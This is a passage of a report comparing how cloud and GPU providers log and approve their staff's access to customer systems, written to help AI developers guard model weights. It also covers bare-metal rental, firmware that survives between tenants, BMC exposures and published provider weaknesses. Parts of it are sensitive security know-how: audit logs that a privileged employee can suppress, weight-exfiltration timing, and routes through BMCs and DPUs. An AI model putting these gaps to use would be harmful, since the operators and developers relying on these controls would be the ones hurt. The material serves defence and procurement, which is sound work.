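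### How a request moves through Microsoft's Customer Lockbox

The main tool on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, is Customer Lockbox, a form of access approval. The analyst Miller (2026) notes in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that it is free but requires an Azure support plan, which could rule out customers who buy support from another company.

Microsoft describes the process in a page from June 2025. Suppose a virtual machine in a developer's cluster keeps crashing.

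1. The developer opens a support ticket. A Microsoft engineer tries to solve the problem with standard tools and data that the service itself generates.
2. If that fails, the engineer asks an internal system for temporary extra permissions. The system considers what the engineer wants to access and how they signed in, and it may also ask a Microsoft manager to approve.
3. If the work requires direct access to customer data, the system creates a Lockbox request and emails the people the developer has chosen as approvers.
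4. An approver reads the request and the original ticket. If the approver agrees, the engineer gets access for the period stated in the request.
5. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access.

Approvers must already hold the required role when the process starts. Requests that concern the customer's whole Microsoft directory currently need approval from someone with the powerful Global Administrator role, but Microsoft is preparing a dedicated approver role, according to Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* (2026).

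Topedia counts 42 Azure services that support Lockbox, the same number as a year earlier. Microsoft's 2025 list includes virtual machines, managed Kubernetes and Azure Storage. It doesn't include Azure Managed Lustre, so a developer should ask whether Lockbox covers it before storing checkpoints there.

### What Lockbox doesn't record

Lockbox records four kinds of event in the customer's activity log: the creation, approval, denial and expiry of a request. Microsoft doesn't mention any record of the commands an engineer ran or the files they opened. Miller writes that Lockbox ensures a complete audit trail for access, but the documentation supports this only for the request and the decision. A developer that approves eight hours of access will know who approved it and when it ended, but not what the engineer did during that time.

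Microsoft gives customers of its office software a fuller record than it gives Azure customers. According to Microsoft, the audit log in the Microsoft 365 version of Lockbox includes every action the engineer takes. The Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD, says these entries show the date, the activity and the engineer's IP address, with "Microsoft Operator" in place of a name. Azure customers can partly make up for the difference. Microsoft's *Approve audit support access requests to VMs using Customer Lockbox for Azure* says that a security agent on the customer's virtual machine can log activity there. The agent can record what an engineer does inside the machine, but it can't observe work on the storage backend.

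Microsoft's engineers can also reach data without a Lockbox request in three situations.

The first is an emergency, such as a major outage. Microsoft also includes urgent work to investigate "a security or abuse incident", a phrase that isn't in the July 2024 version of its page. If someone broke into Azure's own systems, Microsoft's investigators could therefore examine a developer's data without asking, just when the developer would badly want to know. Microsoft says emergencies are rare and mostly don't require access to customer data. Google marks emergency access as auto-approved in the customer's history, but Microsoft's page doesn't mention an equivalent entry.

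Accidental exposure doesn't trigger a Lockbox request either. A network engineer who captures traffic to diagnose a fault may see some customer data, though Microsoft says this rarely involves meaningful amounts. The last exception is external legal demands, which never trigger a request. Google's exception is narrower, since Google omits a log entry only when the law forbids notice.

Microsoft announced a further control for Europe, called Data Guardian, in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*. It plans to have Microsoft staff who live in Europe approve and monitor remote access in real time, and to record that access in a tamper-evident ledger. In May 2026 Microsoft still listed Data Guardian as "Coming soon". The approvers would be Microsoft employees, so Data Guardian wouldn't replace the customer's consent.

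### How Oracle records individual commands

Oracle gives customers by far the most detailed record of staff access, through a free feature called Operator Access Control. Oracle's *Operator Access Control* (June 16, 2026) explains that the feature first removes the accounts and network routes that staff would use to log in. An employee who needs access must then request a specific level of privilege for a set time. If the customer agrees, the system creates a temporary account, sends the employee's commands and keystrokes to the customer, and deletes the account when the session is over. The customer can end the session at any time.

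The levels let customers choose how much access to allow. With diagnostic access, staff can mainly read system logs and run checks, which Oracle says poses no risk of exposing customer data. With control over virtual machines, staff can reach the machines' disks, which Oracle calls a significant data risk. Full access gives them administrator rights on every system except the customer's own virtual machines. Software on the server blocks commands outside the approved level, except under full access.

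Oracle's *Managing and Searching Logs with Operator Access Control* includes a sample record from September 8, 2021, in which an employee ran the command `ps -ef`. This lists the programs running on a machine, and an engineer might use it at the start of almost any repair. The core of the record consists of six lines from the Linux audit system:

- **PROCTITLE** gives the command as it ran, `ps -ef`.
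- **PATH** appears on two lines. One names the program file, `/usr/bin/ps`, and the other names the standard Linux file that loads programs.
- **CWD** gives the folder the employee was working in, the home folder of the temporary account.
- **EXECVE** splits the command into the program, `ps`, and the option, `-ef`.
- **SYSCALL** shows that the command succeeded, which account ran it, and from which terminal.

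Oracle adds the identifiers of the machine and the access request, so a customer can trace this command to the approval that allowed it. The account name is a string of letters and numbers, but each employee has a separate account. Oracle says it will provide personal information about the employee when required. The record doesn't include the list of programs that appeared on the employee's screen.

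The sample probably mixes time zones. The command ran at 09:01:24 and the logging service dated its record 16:01:52 UTC, and UTC is seven hours ahead of US Pacific time in September. If the command's time is Pacific, the record followed about 29 seconds later, which fits Oracle's statement that entries typically appear within 30 seconds.

Customers can also turn on hypervisor logs, which record activity on the hypervisor hosts, according to Oracle's *Managing Infrastructure Access with Operator Access Control*. Providers normally keep such records to themselves. Oracle collects them independently of staff access, so they could show something unusual even when no employee has asked to log in. Oracle keeps both kinds of log for 30 days by default, which is short for investigating an intrusion, so a developer would want to copy them to its own SIEM.

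### Where Oracle's control stops

Like Google's log, Oracle's Operator Access Control doesn't cover automated tools. In shared data centers, Oracle also keeps control of the racks, power equipment and specialized network hardware.

Oracle acknowledges a more serious limit, which is that an employee with full access can stop the audit logs from leaving the system. Oracle's gateway servers also record the connection, but Oracle holds that record. Customers still get a notice when an employee logs in, so a login with no logged commands after it should prompt them to call Oracle.

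Oracle restricts emergency access more than Google or Microsoft does. If the control system fails, Oracle's staff have no other way to log in remotely. They must travel to machines in a customer's own building and work there under escort, while Oracle's own site rules apply to machines in a cloud data center.

Using this control takes customers' time. Oracle asks for an answer within 15 minutes, and if a slower answer leads to an outage, that outage may not count against Oracle's availability guarantee. Customers can approve some or all levels of access in advance, as with AWS's permits, and Oracle's logs and limits still work. Removing the control from a machine may leave the machine fully open to Oracle's staff.

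Unfortunately for AI developers, the control is mainly for databases. It covers Oracle's dedicated Exadata database machines (including those in the AWS, Microsoft and Google clouds), the dedicated version of its Autonomous Database, and Compute Cloud@Customer. Oracle's rented GPU clusters aren't on the list of covered products.

Two related Oracle features don't seem to cover rented GPU clusters. Oracle's *Managed Access Overview* describes approval by up to three people and logs of all actions, but only for subscribers to Managed Access or Break Glass. Oracle's published settings for Managed Access name one main product, "FAAAS", which probably means its Fusion business applications. Oracle's *Overview of Delegate Access Control* concerns support teams for databases and the virtual machines that run them. No public document turned up showing that Oracle offers any of these controls for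 rented GPU clusters, so a developer would have to ask Oracle. Even on bare metal, the developer would want a record of staff access to the firmware, network cards and storage.

### Do these logs only catch honest staff?

All three systems depend heavily on tools that the provider built for legitimate work. Microsoft's Lockbox starts when an engineer submits a request, and Oracle's command log starts when an employee gets a temporary account. Critics can argue that these systems will record honest engineers but miss an intruder who gets in some other way.

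They are right about some intrusions. A developer shouldn't expect a staff-access log to reveal a tenant who breaks out of a virtual machine or someone who has tampered with a BMC, because neither goes through a support request.

But a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen staff account starts with normal staff access. At Google, according to its 2020 paper, that means using tools that check the person's role and stated reason before releasing any data. Google also said in 2018 that its logs covered access at every layer, not only through its public interfaces. The person misusing the access may have to use the same tools as other staff, and the customer can then notice if the log cites a support case it never opened.

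How much staff access the logs capture depends on how well the provider has closed other routes, which customers can't check from the logs. Customers therefore also need assurance that those routes are closed, of the kind AWS offers for Nitro. Oracle combines logging with closed routes on its database machines by removing the usual logins before it starts recording the temporary ones, and its hypervisor logs record activity whether or not anyone has asked for access. A frontier developer would benefit from the same combination on a GPU cluster, but among these three companies, the one with the most detailed records is not the one that covers the most training hardware.

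| | Google | Microsoft Azure | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What triggers a record** | Staff access to customer content | A request for direct access to customer data | An access request, a login or a command; hypervisor activity separately |
| **Detail** | Resource, action, reason, location, employer, job category | Request and decision; no engineer commands documented | Each command and keystroke |
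| **Delay** | About 13 seconds in the sample; no documented maximum | Request arrives before access; no log delay documented | Typically within 30 seconds |
| **Approval** | Optional; automatic in urgent outages and for legal requests | Required once Lockbox is on; expires after four days | Required, but customers can approve in advance |
| **Main exclusions** | Automated systems, legal bans on notice, resource names | Emergencies, security investigations, accidental exposure, legal demands | Automated tools, shared racks and network hardware |
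| **GPU clusters** | Virtual machines, Kubernetes and storage, including Managed Lustre; also TPUs | Virtual machines, Kubernetes and Azure Storage; Managed Lustre not listed | Not among the covered products |

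## What specialist GPU clouds report to their customers

CoreWeave lets customers approve each staff login to the servers that train their models and later get a list of the commands staff ran. This is similar to Oracle's command records, but for GPU clusters. The feature is optional and covers CoreWeave's managed Kubernetes service, according to its April 9, 2026 release note, *Support Access Management*. Crusoe and NVIDIA offer parts of this feature, while most other specialist GPU clouds publish nothing comparable.

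### How CoreWeave's staff ask for access

CoreWeave writes that its employees have no standing access to customers' environments and must request access for a limited time. This applies to every customer, but customers decide on the requests themselves only if they have asked CoreWeave's support team to turn on Support Access Management. For other customers, CoreWeave presumably decides.

A CoreWeave engineer who needs access to investigate a problem, such as a server that keeps dropping off the network, requests it through Teleport, a commercial tool for controlling logins. The engineer can reach Teleport only through CoreWeave's corporate network, on a device that CoreWeave monitors. The request includes the system, the permissions and the reason. As of July 31, 2026, CoreWeave emails the request to the approvers chosen by the customer. In June, requests still went by default to a shared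 Slack channel, where any of the customer's employees in the channel could see them, according to CoreWeave's *Support access management*.

Approvers have two hours to answer, compared with four days at Microsoft. If nobody answers, the request expires and the engineer doesn't get access. If an approver agrees, access lasts eight hours by default, after which CoreWeave ends the session. CoreWeave requires customers who use the feature to watch for requests at all times, and recommends having approvers in several time zones. Time spent waiting for an answer doesn't count as downtime under CoreWeave's service guarantees.

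A CoreWeave engineer can request one of two roles inside the Kubernetes cluster. One gives read access to most things but not Secrets, where Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys. The other gives full access to everything. Approvers who think a role is too powerful can deny the request and wait for CoreWeave to send another.

Engineers can also ask to log in to the physical servers underneath the cluster, for example to run network diagnostics. They typically use an account with administrator ("sudo") access. Approvers should be most careful with these requests, because the model's weights are in the servers' memory during training.

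If the request system fails and CoreWeave needs immediate access, it asks the customer for written approval by Slack or email. This is stricter than Google's automatic approval during urgent outages, because someone at the customer must still agree. But a chat message is weaker evidence of who is asking than a request in Teleport, and CoreWeave doesn't explain how these approvals would appear in the logs. A developer could decide in advance who may give written approval and how to confirm that a request is real.

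### Three logs, and the wait for the most useful one

CoreWeave can give customers three kinds of log about support access.

| Log | Contents | How the customer gets it | How long CoreWeave keeps it for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request log (Teleport audit log) | Every request, approval and denial | Forwarded in real time | No commitment |
| Kubernetes audit log | Every command to the cluster's management interface, with the user and their authorization | On a CoreWeave dashboard, or forwarded in real time | No commitment |
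| Session log | Commands the employee ran during approved access | On request, within 24 hours | 12 months from the start of the session |

The missing commitments matter because companies often discover intrusions months after they happen. A developer that turned on Support Access Management but never set up log forwarding might find that records of older requests and approvals are gone. CoreWeave warns that it may not be able to resend logs it has already forwarded, so the developer also needs to keep its copies safe.

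The Kubernetes audit log covers the control plane and contains commands from both the customer and CoreWeave's employees. CoreWeave says it never impersonates people in the customer's organization, which should make its employees' entries easier to pick out.

But an engineer who logs in to a physical server can work there without sending commands through Kubernetes. Of the three, only the session log then records what the engineer did. So customers wait longest for details of administrator access to a server, even though it is the most powerful kind. They know immediately that someone asked for access, but they have to request the list of commands and may wait a day for it.

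A day is long enough to steal a model's weights, since copying ten terabytes in 24 hours takes a connection of slightly less than one gigabit per second, which is slow for a data center. Session logs are therefore better for investigating a theft than for stopping one. A developer could still request the log after every session and compare it with the reason the engineer gave. CoreWeave would check that one of the customer's approvers had made or approved the request. It stores the logs for 12 months, much longer than Oracle's default of 30 days.

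Customers can shorten the wait by running their own security software on the servers. CoreWeave says customers can install Falco and Tetragon, which monitor what programs do on a machine. An engineer with administrator rights might be able to interfere with these tools, so the developer would want their records sent elsewhere immediately and an alarm if the records stopped arriving.

In *The bar CISOs should set for AI infrastructure*, CoreWeave's security chief argues that audit logs should reach the customer's existing security tools in real time, and that "Waiting for a forensic export after an incident is already too late." The session logs don't meet this standard, but the request and Kubernetes logs do if the customer sets up forwarding. The article lists seven questions to ask any AI cloud, including whether its data can stream into the customer's SIEM. None of the questions is about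 whether customers can see what the provider's staff did.

### What Telemetry Relay can forward

CoreWeave forwards logs through a service called Telemetry Relay. Customers used to need help from CoreWeave's support team to set it up, but since June 2026 they have been able to forward audit logs themselves, according to a CoreWeave release note. As of July 28, 2026, CoreWeave lets them choose among four streams:

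- actions in CoreWeave's web console
- commands to CoreWeave's programming interface
- commands to the Kubernetes interface
- Kubernetes events, which are notices about things like a container failing to start

The logs can go to a web address, such as one for the customer's SIEM, or to AWS storage. Logs from Support Access Management can go to the same places if the customer has turned it on. Without that feature, the customer gets mostly a history of its own activity.

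Customers who want data from the layers underneath have to ask CoreWeave's support team, which assesses whether the request is feasible and how long it would take. As of March 2026, this platform data included logs from the servers' operating system kernels, the network fabric and the Kubernetes control plane, as well as measurements from GPUs, network equipment and BMCs, according to an earlier version of CoreWeave's *Introduction to Telemetry Relay*.

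A developer should try to arrange this before training begins. Kernel logs can help show when a server restarted, and fabric logs may show that a network link went down at the same time. The logs might not show who caused the problem, but the developer could compare the times with CoreWeave's explanation.

The March list includes BMC metrics but no BMC logs, which makes the BMC data less useful for security. Metrics are measurements taken at intervals, such as a server's temperature or power use. A customer would need a log to find out who logged in remotely or updated the firmware. CoreWeave says the DPU cards can export both logs and metrics, but the only DPU data on the list is metrics from the DPU's management controller.

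CoreWeave has also become more cautious in its claims about delivery. In March it advertised "guaranteed delivery" of the data, but by July it promised only "reliable delivery". A few missing temperature readings hardly matter, but a security team has to investigate a gap in an audit log because either a fault or an intruder could have caused it.

### The claim that customers see what CoreWeave sees

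On the product page for its monitoring service, CoreWeave Observe, CoreWeave tells customers, "You see what we see." It says they have the same visibility into performance, server status, automatic server management, and storage and network metrics. This can help an engineer work out why a training run has slowed down. But the claim is about running the cluster, not about the records CoreWeave's security team would use to investigate a CoreWeave employee.

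The product page also advertises audit logs "from all services". The more specific Telemetry Relay documentation lists the available streams, and none covers administrators' work on the storage backend. Developers are better off relying on that list.

Some of the performance data can still help with security. Observe shows in real time how much traffic each server exchanges with the internet. CoreWeave presents this as a way to find inefficient workloads, but a developer could also set an alert for terabytes leaving a server that normally sends very little. Such an alert wouldn't catch a copy made on the storage backend or sent over the management network.

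### Crusoe's switch and its list of live sessions

Crusoe turns off support access to its managed Kubernetes clusters by default, and a customer can turn it on with a command, according to Crusoe's *Support Access*, an undated page with an example from March 2026. Customers with older clusters also have to install a small software package that creates the necessary permissions.

The customer chooses between two roles for Crusoe's staff. A read-only engineer can look at the cluster's resources, logs and metrics. An operator can also run diagnostic commands and help change the configuration. Crusoe says neither role allows its staff to open secrets or the data inside the customer's containers.

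While access is on, the customer can list the active sessions. Each entry includes the role, an identifier for the engineer, the reason, and when access began and will end. In Crusoe's example, an engineer gets 28 hours of access with the reason "This is a test!"

Crusoe's documentation doesn't describe a step in which the customer approves each session. While the customer leaves the switch on, authorized engineers can start sessions under the roles the customer has allowed. A developer that turned on access for one repair and forgot to turn it off would be relying on someone to check the list.

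The list also shows only current sessions. A customer that checked it on Monday and Friday could miss a session on Wednesday. Saving the list automatically every few minutes would help, but it wouldn't show what the engineer did. Crusoe doesn't mention a session log like CoreWeave's.

Switching off access doesn't end it immediately, because Kubernetes can't cancel a certificate it has already issued. An engineer who is in the cluster can keep working until the certificate expires, which in Crusoe's example would be more than 26 hours after the session began. To end access immediately, the customer has to remove the package that contains the permissions.

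Even then, diagnostic programs from the visit may still be running in parts of the cluster that Crusoe manages, and Crusoe has a separate checklist for removing them. It gives the example of "node-shell", which, as the name suggests, opens a command line on the server itself. A developer should ask how Crusoe enforces its limits on data access there.

The switch applies to the Kubernetes cluster, but Crusoe also runs a hypervisor beneath it. *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of GPU clouds by the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that Crusoe and Nebius use virtual machines even though they don't divide their GPU servers among customers. Virtual machines make storage and network isolation easier to manage. They also give the provider's staff another layer to work in, and Crusoe's list of sessions isn't described as covering that layer.

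### NVIDIA's temporary access to Lepton

NVIDIA has a similar feature on DGX Cloud Lepton, a platform that gives developers access to GPUs from several cloud companies. NVIDIA calls it "break glass" access, a common name for emergency access, but it is ordinary access approval. Support staff ask to enter a workspace and wait until one of the customer's administrators agrees, according to NVIDIA's *Break Glass Access for Support* (2026).

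The request includes the employee's email address, which identifies the person more clearly than Google's job categories or Crusoe's identifiers. It also gives the reason, the duration and the level of access. A "viewer" can view the workspace, while a "user" can do whatever an ordinary member of the customer's organization can. The administrator can end the access early.

NVIDIA records every action its support staff take in the workspace and tells customers where to find the audit logs. Customers don't have to request these logs, as they do with CoreWeave's session logs. NVIDIA doesn't publish a maximum delay for log entries or say how long it keeps them.

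The feature covers only the workspace. If another company owns the underlying servers, its technicians can work on the hardware without entering the workspace, and an NVIDIA log of support visits wouldn't include that work.

### What the other neoclouds document

**Nebius** keeps good records of the customer's own activity. Its audit log includes management commands and, if the customer selects them, individual reads and writes in file storage, so it could show that someone with a stolen customer password had downloaded a checkpoint. However, the log's search fields, listed in a Nebius software library, identify people by their user account in the customer's organization and programs by their service account. No documented field identifies a Nebius employee.

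Nebius' audit log export delivers events for a fixed period, once per request, according to Nebius' *How to export audit events to Object Storage*. A customer can instead use the monitoring company Datadog, which also collects Kubernetes audit logs and the text that virtual machines print to their serial consoles, according to Datadog's *Nebius Cloud*. The console text could help show that a machine restarted unexpectedly. Nebius doesn't guarantee a service level for audit logs, according to its terms for the service, *Audit logs* (2025).

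A Nebius page from 2024 or earlier says that employees entered its production systems through a gateway that logged and saved every session. At about the same time, customers could request log records about their resources and expect them within a month, according to Nebius' *Data requests*. The offer didn't specify whether these included staff sessions, and the current support page, Nebius' *Support tickets*, doesn't mention this offer. Nebius' *SOC 2* says customers can get an independent SOC 2 Type II report if they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

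**Lambda** keeps its audit log for six months. Lambda's *Access and security* lists 27 kinds of event that the log records, including launching a cluster, deleting a login key and reading the details of a workspace. None covers a Lambda employee entering a server or anyone reading a stored file, although Lambda's support engineers work on physical hosts, networks and storage, according to Lambda's *Support*.

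We found no public document from **Together AI** that covers staff access to GPU clusters. Its *Privacy and security* is mostly about the prompts that customers send to hosted models, and its *GPU Clusters* (March 2026) describes permissions for the customer's own users and ways to repair failed servers. SemiAnalysis notes that Together relies on many outside data center and GPU partners, so some of the relevant records may belong to a company with which the customer has no contract.

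**Nscale** is the hardest to judge. The IT reseller Computacenter offers Nscale's cloud to the UK public sector, and the government's marketplace asks sellers what audit information customers get about the supplier's own activity. In *AI Platform As A Service on Nscale Sovereign AI Cloud*, Computacenter answers that users can access this information in real time and that it is kept for at least 12 months. If it includes records of staff logins to storage and management hardware, this is a better offer than CoreWeave's. But the answer looks like a choice from a standard form, and Computacenter doesn't say what the information includes. A customer should ask to see a sample before relying on it.

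Nscale's documentation is mostly about diagnosing faults. *Logs for troubleshooting* asks customers who report a broken server to collect data from the server's BMC, using a BMC address and password. Some Nscale customers can therefore get information directly from a layer that other neoclouds keep to themselves, including after an unexplained power cycle. The guide doesn't say whether the data includes other people's logins. Nscale publishes a table of security responsibilities only for its managed AI services. It tells customers who rent computing, networking or storage to contact its help desk.

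**Fluidstack** advertises that its engineers "maintain and monitor your cluster directly", with access controls and audit logs. On its page *Security built for high-stakes AI* (copyright 2025), the company also promises "full audit trails for accountability", but doesn't offer customers a copy.

In the table, "none found" means that no public document turned up, not that the company lacks the feature.

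| Provider | Customer approval | Record that staff came in | Record of what staff did | Date of documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Each request, if the customer turns on the feature | In real time | Kubernetes commands in real time; server commands on request | July 2026 |
| Crusoe | On/off switch for each cluster | List of live sessions | None found | Undated; example from March 2026 |
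| NVIDIA DGX Cloud Lepton | Each request | List of requests and audit log | Actions in the workspace | 2026 |
| Nebius | None found | None found | None found | Undated; log terms from April 2025 |
| Lambda | None found | None found | None found | Undated |
| Together AI | None found | None found | None found | Undated; cluster page from March 2026 |
| Nscale | None found | Real-time supplier audit information, according to Computacenter | Contents not described | Undated |
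| Fluidstack | None found | Company keeps audit trails; no customer copy found | No customer copy found | 2025 |

### The layers that none of them reports

None of these companies, except possibly Nscale, documents that it gives customers a record of what staff did on BMCs, DPUs, hypervisors, network switches or storage backends, or of who entered the building. Nscale mentions audit information but does not describe it.

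Outside testers can't easily fill these gaps. For example, the free tool that accompanies SemiAnalysis' *Most Neoclouds Suck at Security* checks only what customers can test themselves.

CoreWeave lists two systems under Support Access Management, the Kubernetes cluster and the physical servers beneath it. The most worrying omission for a developer is the storage backend, which holds the checkpoints. An employee working on separate storage servers might therefore never need the customer's approval under this feature, and the customer's logs could record every support visit to the cluster but not that employee's access to storage.

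Automated maintenance is also missing, as it is at Google and Oracle. CoreWeave's requests come from employees, but its security chief wants software to repair misconfigured servers without waiting for a person. That is sensible for a large cluster, but such repairs may never produce a request that customers can question. Customers can still follow the status of their servers in Observe.

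## The case for renting bare machines and keeping the provider out

A developer can try to rely less on its provider's logs by renting whole servers, installing its own operating system and deleting every account that the provider's staff could use to log in. If someone from the provider then tries to log in, the attempt appears in the developer's own records within seconds, without the provider having to agree to share it.

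The largest AI developers already work roughly this way, according to SemiAnalysis. They rent bare-metal clusters and generally give the operator read-only access, so its engineers can inspect faults but can't change anything. SemiAnalysis makes the claim in one sentence and doesn't name the developers or cite a contract. The claim is still plausible because a frontier developer has the staff to run its own systems and spends enough to set terms.

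### What full control gives the developer

In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud*, Mosayyebzadeh, Mohan and colleagues (2019) went further than any commercial cloud in keeping the provider out. They objected that tenants had to trust the honesty and competence of a provider whose internal operations they could barely see. Their alternative, Bolted, requires the provider to run only one software service, which separates each tenant's servers from everyone else's on the network. The prototype of this service had just over 3,000 lines of code.

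Tenants can run the rest themselves. A newly rented server waits in an "airlock", cut off from the tenant's other machines, until the tenant's own software has checked its firmware. The tenant then installs its operating system and hands out encryption keys. Servers store nothing on local disks, so the tenant doesn't have to trust the provider to erase them afterward. The provider is still responsible for physical security and for keeping the service available.

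The prototype could prepare a server in about three minutes. With all the protections on, programs that mostly compute ran at nearly full speed, while programs that move a lot of data slowed by around 30%. Training servers exchange data constantly, so before committing to encrypting that traffic, a developer would want to measure how much it slows training.

The main advantage of an ordinary bare-metal rental is better monitoring. The developer can record every login and command on its servers, send the records elsewhere immediately, and set an alarm for any new account. Customers of CoreWeave's managed service, by contrast, may wait a day for the list of commands an engineer ran.

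Managed services also limit what customers can install. CoreWeave includes CrowdStrike, a commercial security program, in its managed clusters by default and lets customers add some tools of their own. Nanos, Nishball and Patel, in *CoreWeave*, report that many advanced users find the company's restrictions too tight. By default, users can't run systemd, the standard Linux program for managing background services, or many of the tools that measure processor activity. CoreWeave also sells bare metal without a managed scheduler.

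### What SemiAnalysis found at 25 providers

On August 30, 2026, SemiAnalysis published results that help explain why a developer might want to keep its provider out of the machines it rents. From April to July, its team extensively tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. SemiAnalysis rates these companies and sells research about the industry, so it benefits from striking findings. Providers also lend it clusters to test, which gives it access that few other outsiders have.

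The team compared software versions with public security bulletins and checked how providers had set up their networks, storage and monitoring. It also interviewed providers and customers about things it couldn't test. It looked only for known weaknesses, some of which were more than three years old.

The worst case was a provider whose tenants shared one Kubernetes control plane and whose software was more than two years out of date. The testers could see details of other tenants and, by combining several weaknesses, run code in another tenant's environment, which they demonstrated on a second tenant they owned. One of the real tenants was a prominent company selling access to AI models. The provider fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months.

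At another provider, the testers' first monitoring dashboard showed a stranger's machine next to their own. The provider corrected the display, but the key behind the dashboard still gave access to every tenant's logs and metrics. The tenants included banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. The data included GPU use, project names and firewall activity. A rival could use it to learn when a large training run had started, though not to obtain a model's weights. The tenants would probably have had no record of anyone reading their data, because the reading happened in the provider's monitoring system.

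SemiAnalysis found badly separated GPU networks on two clusters. On one, its testers could see 532 hostnames and endpoints, including the names of other customers, because a default group containing every machine was still active. They stopped there and told the provider. This test seems to have taken place in November 2025, before the main round. The provider's marketing team later asked SemiAnalysis twice to remove or rephrase the finding, and SemiAnalysis refused.

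On the other cluster, the testers' four servers couldn't reach one another properly but could find 80 machines on the network. The provider also confirmed that **its own key gave administrator access to every server** in the cluster without a password. This finding matters most for provider-side compromise, since anyone who stole the key could log in to all of them. The provider blamed one of the network mistakes on the rush to hand over the machines, but SemiAnalysis doesn't report an explanation for the key.

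SemiAnalysis also lists common design mistakes, including systems that let the provider's employees get privileged access to a tenant's logs and dashboards without the tenant's permission. It doesn't say how many providers allow this.

The article gives no count for most of the other weaknesses either, so a reader can't estimate how likely a particular company is to have any of them. But a provider has good reason to prepare a cluster well before lending it to a reviewer, which makes such basic failures more worrying. Before publication, SemiAnalysis either checked each fix itself or received written confirmation of it.

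Renting whole servers and running its own software would protect a developer from only some of these problems.

| Weakness | Would bare metal with the developer's own software help? |
|---|---|
| Outdated control plane shared by several tenants | Yes, if the developer runs its own |
| Programs that can break out of their containers | Yes, against other tenants, because none shares the server |
| Provider key that opens every server | Yes, once the developer removes it |
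| Dashboard key that reads every tenant's metrics | In part; the provider still measures its own network and hardware |
| Staff access to tenant logs without permission | In part; the developer keeps its operating system logs to itself |
| Poorly separated GPU network | No |
| Open BMC network | No |
| Storage that doesn't enforce permissions | No, although the developer can encrypt its files |
| DPU that the server's administrator can alter | No; it matters more, because every tenant is an administrator |

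### What a bare-metal customer still can't see

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is the most serious gap. Eclypsium, which sells firmware security, says a BMC has continual access to the server's files and memory because its job includes reinstalling the system. It can also send data to an outside network. Someone who controls the BMC can therefore read from the server without logging in to the operating system, where the developer's monitoring runs.

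The developer might notice a side effect, such as an unexplained restart, but restarts are common. Nanos and colleagues cite Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, which had 466 interruptions in 54 days, only 47 of them for planned upgrades. At nearly nine interruptions a day, an engineer is unlikely to suspect that an intruder caused any one of them.

The DPU presents a similar problem. CoreWeave's DPUs enforce the firewall rules and help start each server over the network. If someone changed a DPU's rules, the server's operating system might behave exactly as before.

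Protecting a server's DPU and BMC from tenants widens this gap, because customers then depend more on the provider for any record of what happened on those devices. SemiAnalysis explains that NVIDIA's DPUs by default trust the administrator of the server they are in, and on rented bare metal that is the customer. Providers should therefore lock the customer out of the card, but the customer then also loses access to the card's hardware counters. CoreWeave likewise disables the connections between a server's operating system and its BMC, which keeps malicious tenants away from the BMC but also prevents honest ones from reading its log through those connections.

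SemiAnalysis found both separation failures with a standard diagnostic package, so a developer can test the GPU network too, by regularly listing the machines visible from its servers and investigating any it doesn't recognize. The list won't show who logged in to a switch or changed its settings. Renting bare metal also doesn't let the developer see any more of a shared storage backend, where its checkpoints may be.

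### Why altered firmware can remain after a wipe

When a server moves to a new customer, the provider normally erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system. This doesn't replace the BMC's firmware or the DPU's own operating system, which is stored on the card. Unless the provider rewrites each of them separately, the new customer gets any changes the previous customer made to them.

SemiAnalysis warns about this for DPUs in their default mode, which lets the server's administrator install a complete new system on the card. In initial checks of only a handful of providers, it found at least one server where the tenant's side had an open connection to the DPU.

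In February 2019, Eclypsium published Cloudborne, a demonstration of the problem with BMCs. Its researchers rented a bare-metal server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless one-bit change to a comment in the BMC's firmware, and added a BMC user. They returned the server, then rented the same one again from a different account and recognized it by its serial number.

IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra user but not the altered firmware. The BMC's administrator password was also unchanged, and its log still contained entries from before the server was returned. Those entries were a privacy problem, because a new customer could learn what the previous one had done. They also show that the BMC was keeping a record that a provider could have given to its customers.

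IBM rated the issue as low severity, while Eclypsium rated it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The Register (2019) pointed out Eclypsium's commercial interest in firmware security. IBM reportedly began rewriting the firmware between customers, but Eclypsium said on February 26 that it still had unauthorized access to bare metal in IBM's cloud, according to Tech Monitor.

Cloudborne was about one customer harming the next, but a provider's employee could leave altered firmware in the same place. Mosayyebzadeh and colleagues list both threats. In either case, the developer's monitoring starts too late, because the firmware was altered before the developer installed its operating system.

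Practice has improved at some providers since 2019. Oracle says it reinstalls firmware between customers. CoreWeave starts each server from a clean system before another tenant can use it. According to Nanos and colleagues, CoreWeave also checks firmware cryptographically and uses Eclypsium's product to scan for weaknesses. In 2026, SemiAnalysis still found providers that passed machines from one tenant to the next without setting them up from scratch.

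### BMC attacks in 2025 and 2026

For years, most of the evidence about BMCs came from researchers showing what an attacker could do. Then, in June 2025, CISA added a BMC flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities (CISA, 2025). The flaw was in AMI's MegaRAC, a widely used type of BMC software, and let an intruder get past the login. Eclypsium, whose researchers discovered the flaw, reports in *A Historic First* that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. CISA's alert doesn't identify any victims.

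In July 2026 the data center security company Lava reported finding 36,872 BMCs that anyone could reach from the internet. About two-thirds gave out information that could help a stranger work out a password, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). The stranger would do the guessing on their own computers, so the BMC's log wouldn't show a series of failed logins. One login page displayed a ransom note, so someone had clearly got into that BMC, though nobody has confirmed that the server's data was encrypted.

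Two of the exposed BMCs belonged to an American company that rents out bare-metal GPU servers. Lava recovered both passwords, stopped there and reported the problem, and the company closed the exposure. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, quotes Lava's head of research, Michael Katchinskiy, as saying that BMCs often get "far less monitoring and protection than the systems they manage". If he is right, customers can't assume that their provider monitors the layers they can't monitor themselves.

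The following month HD Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented 123 confirmed vulnerabilities, most of them unpatched, in products from eight vendors. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that some of the affected devices controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had no password on their login page.

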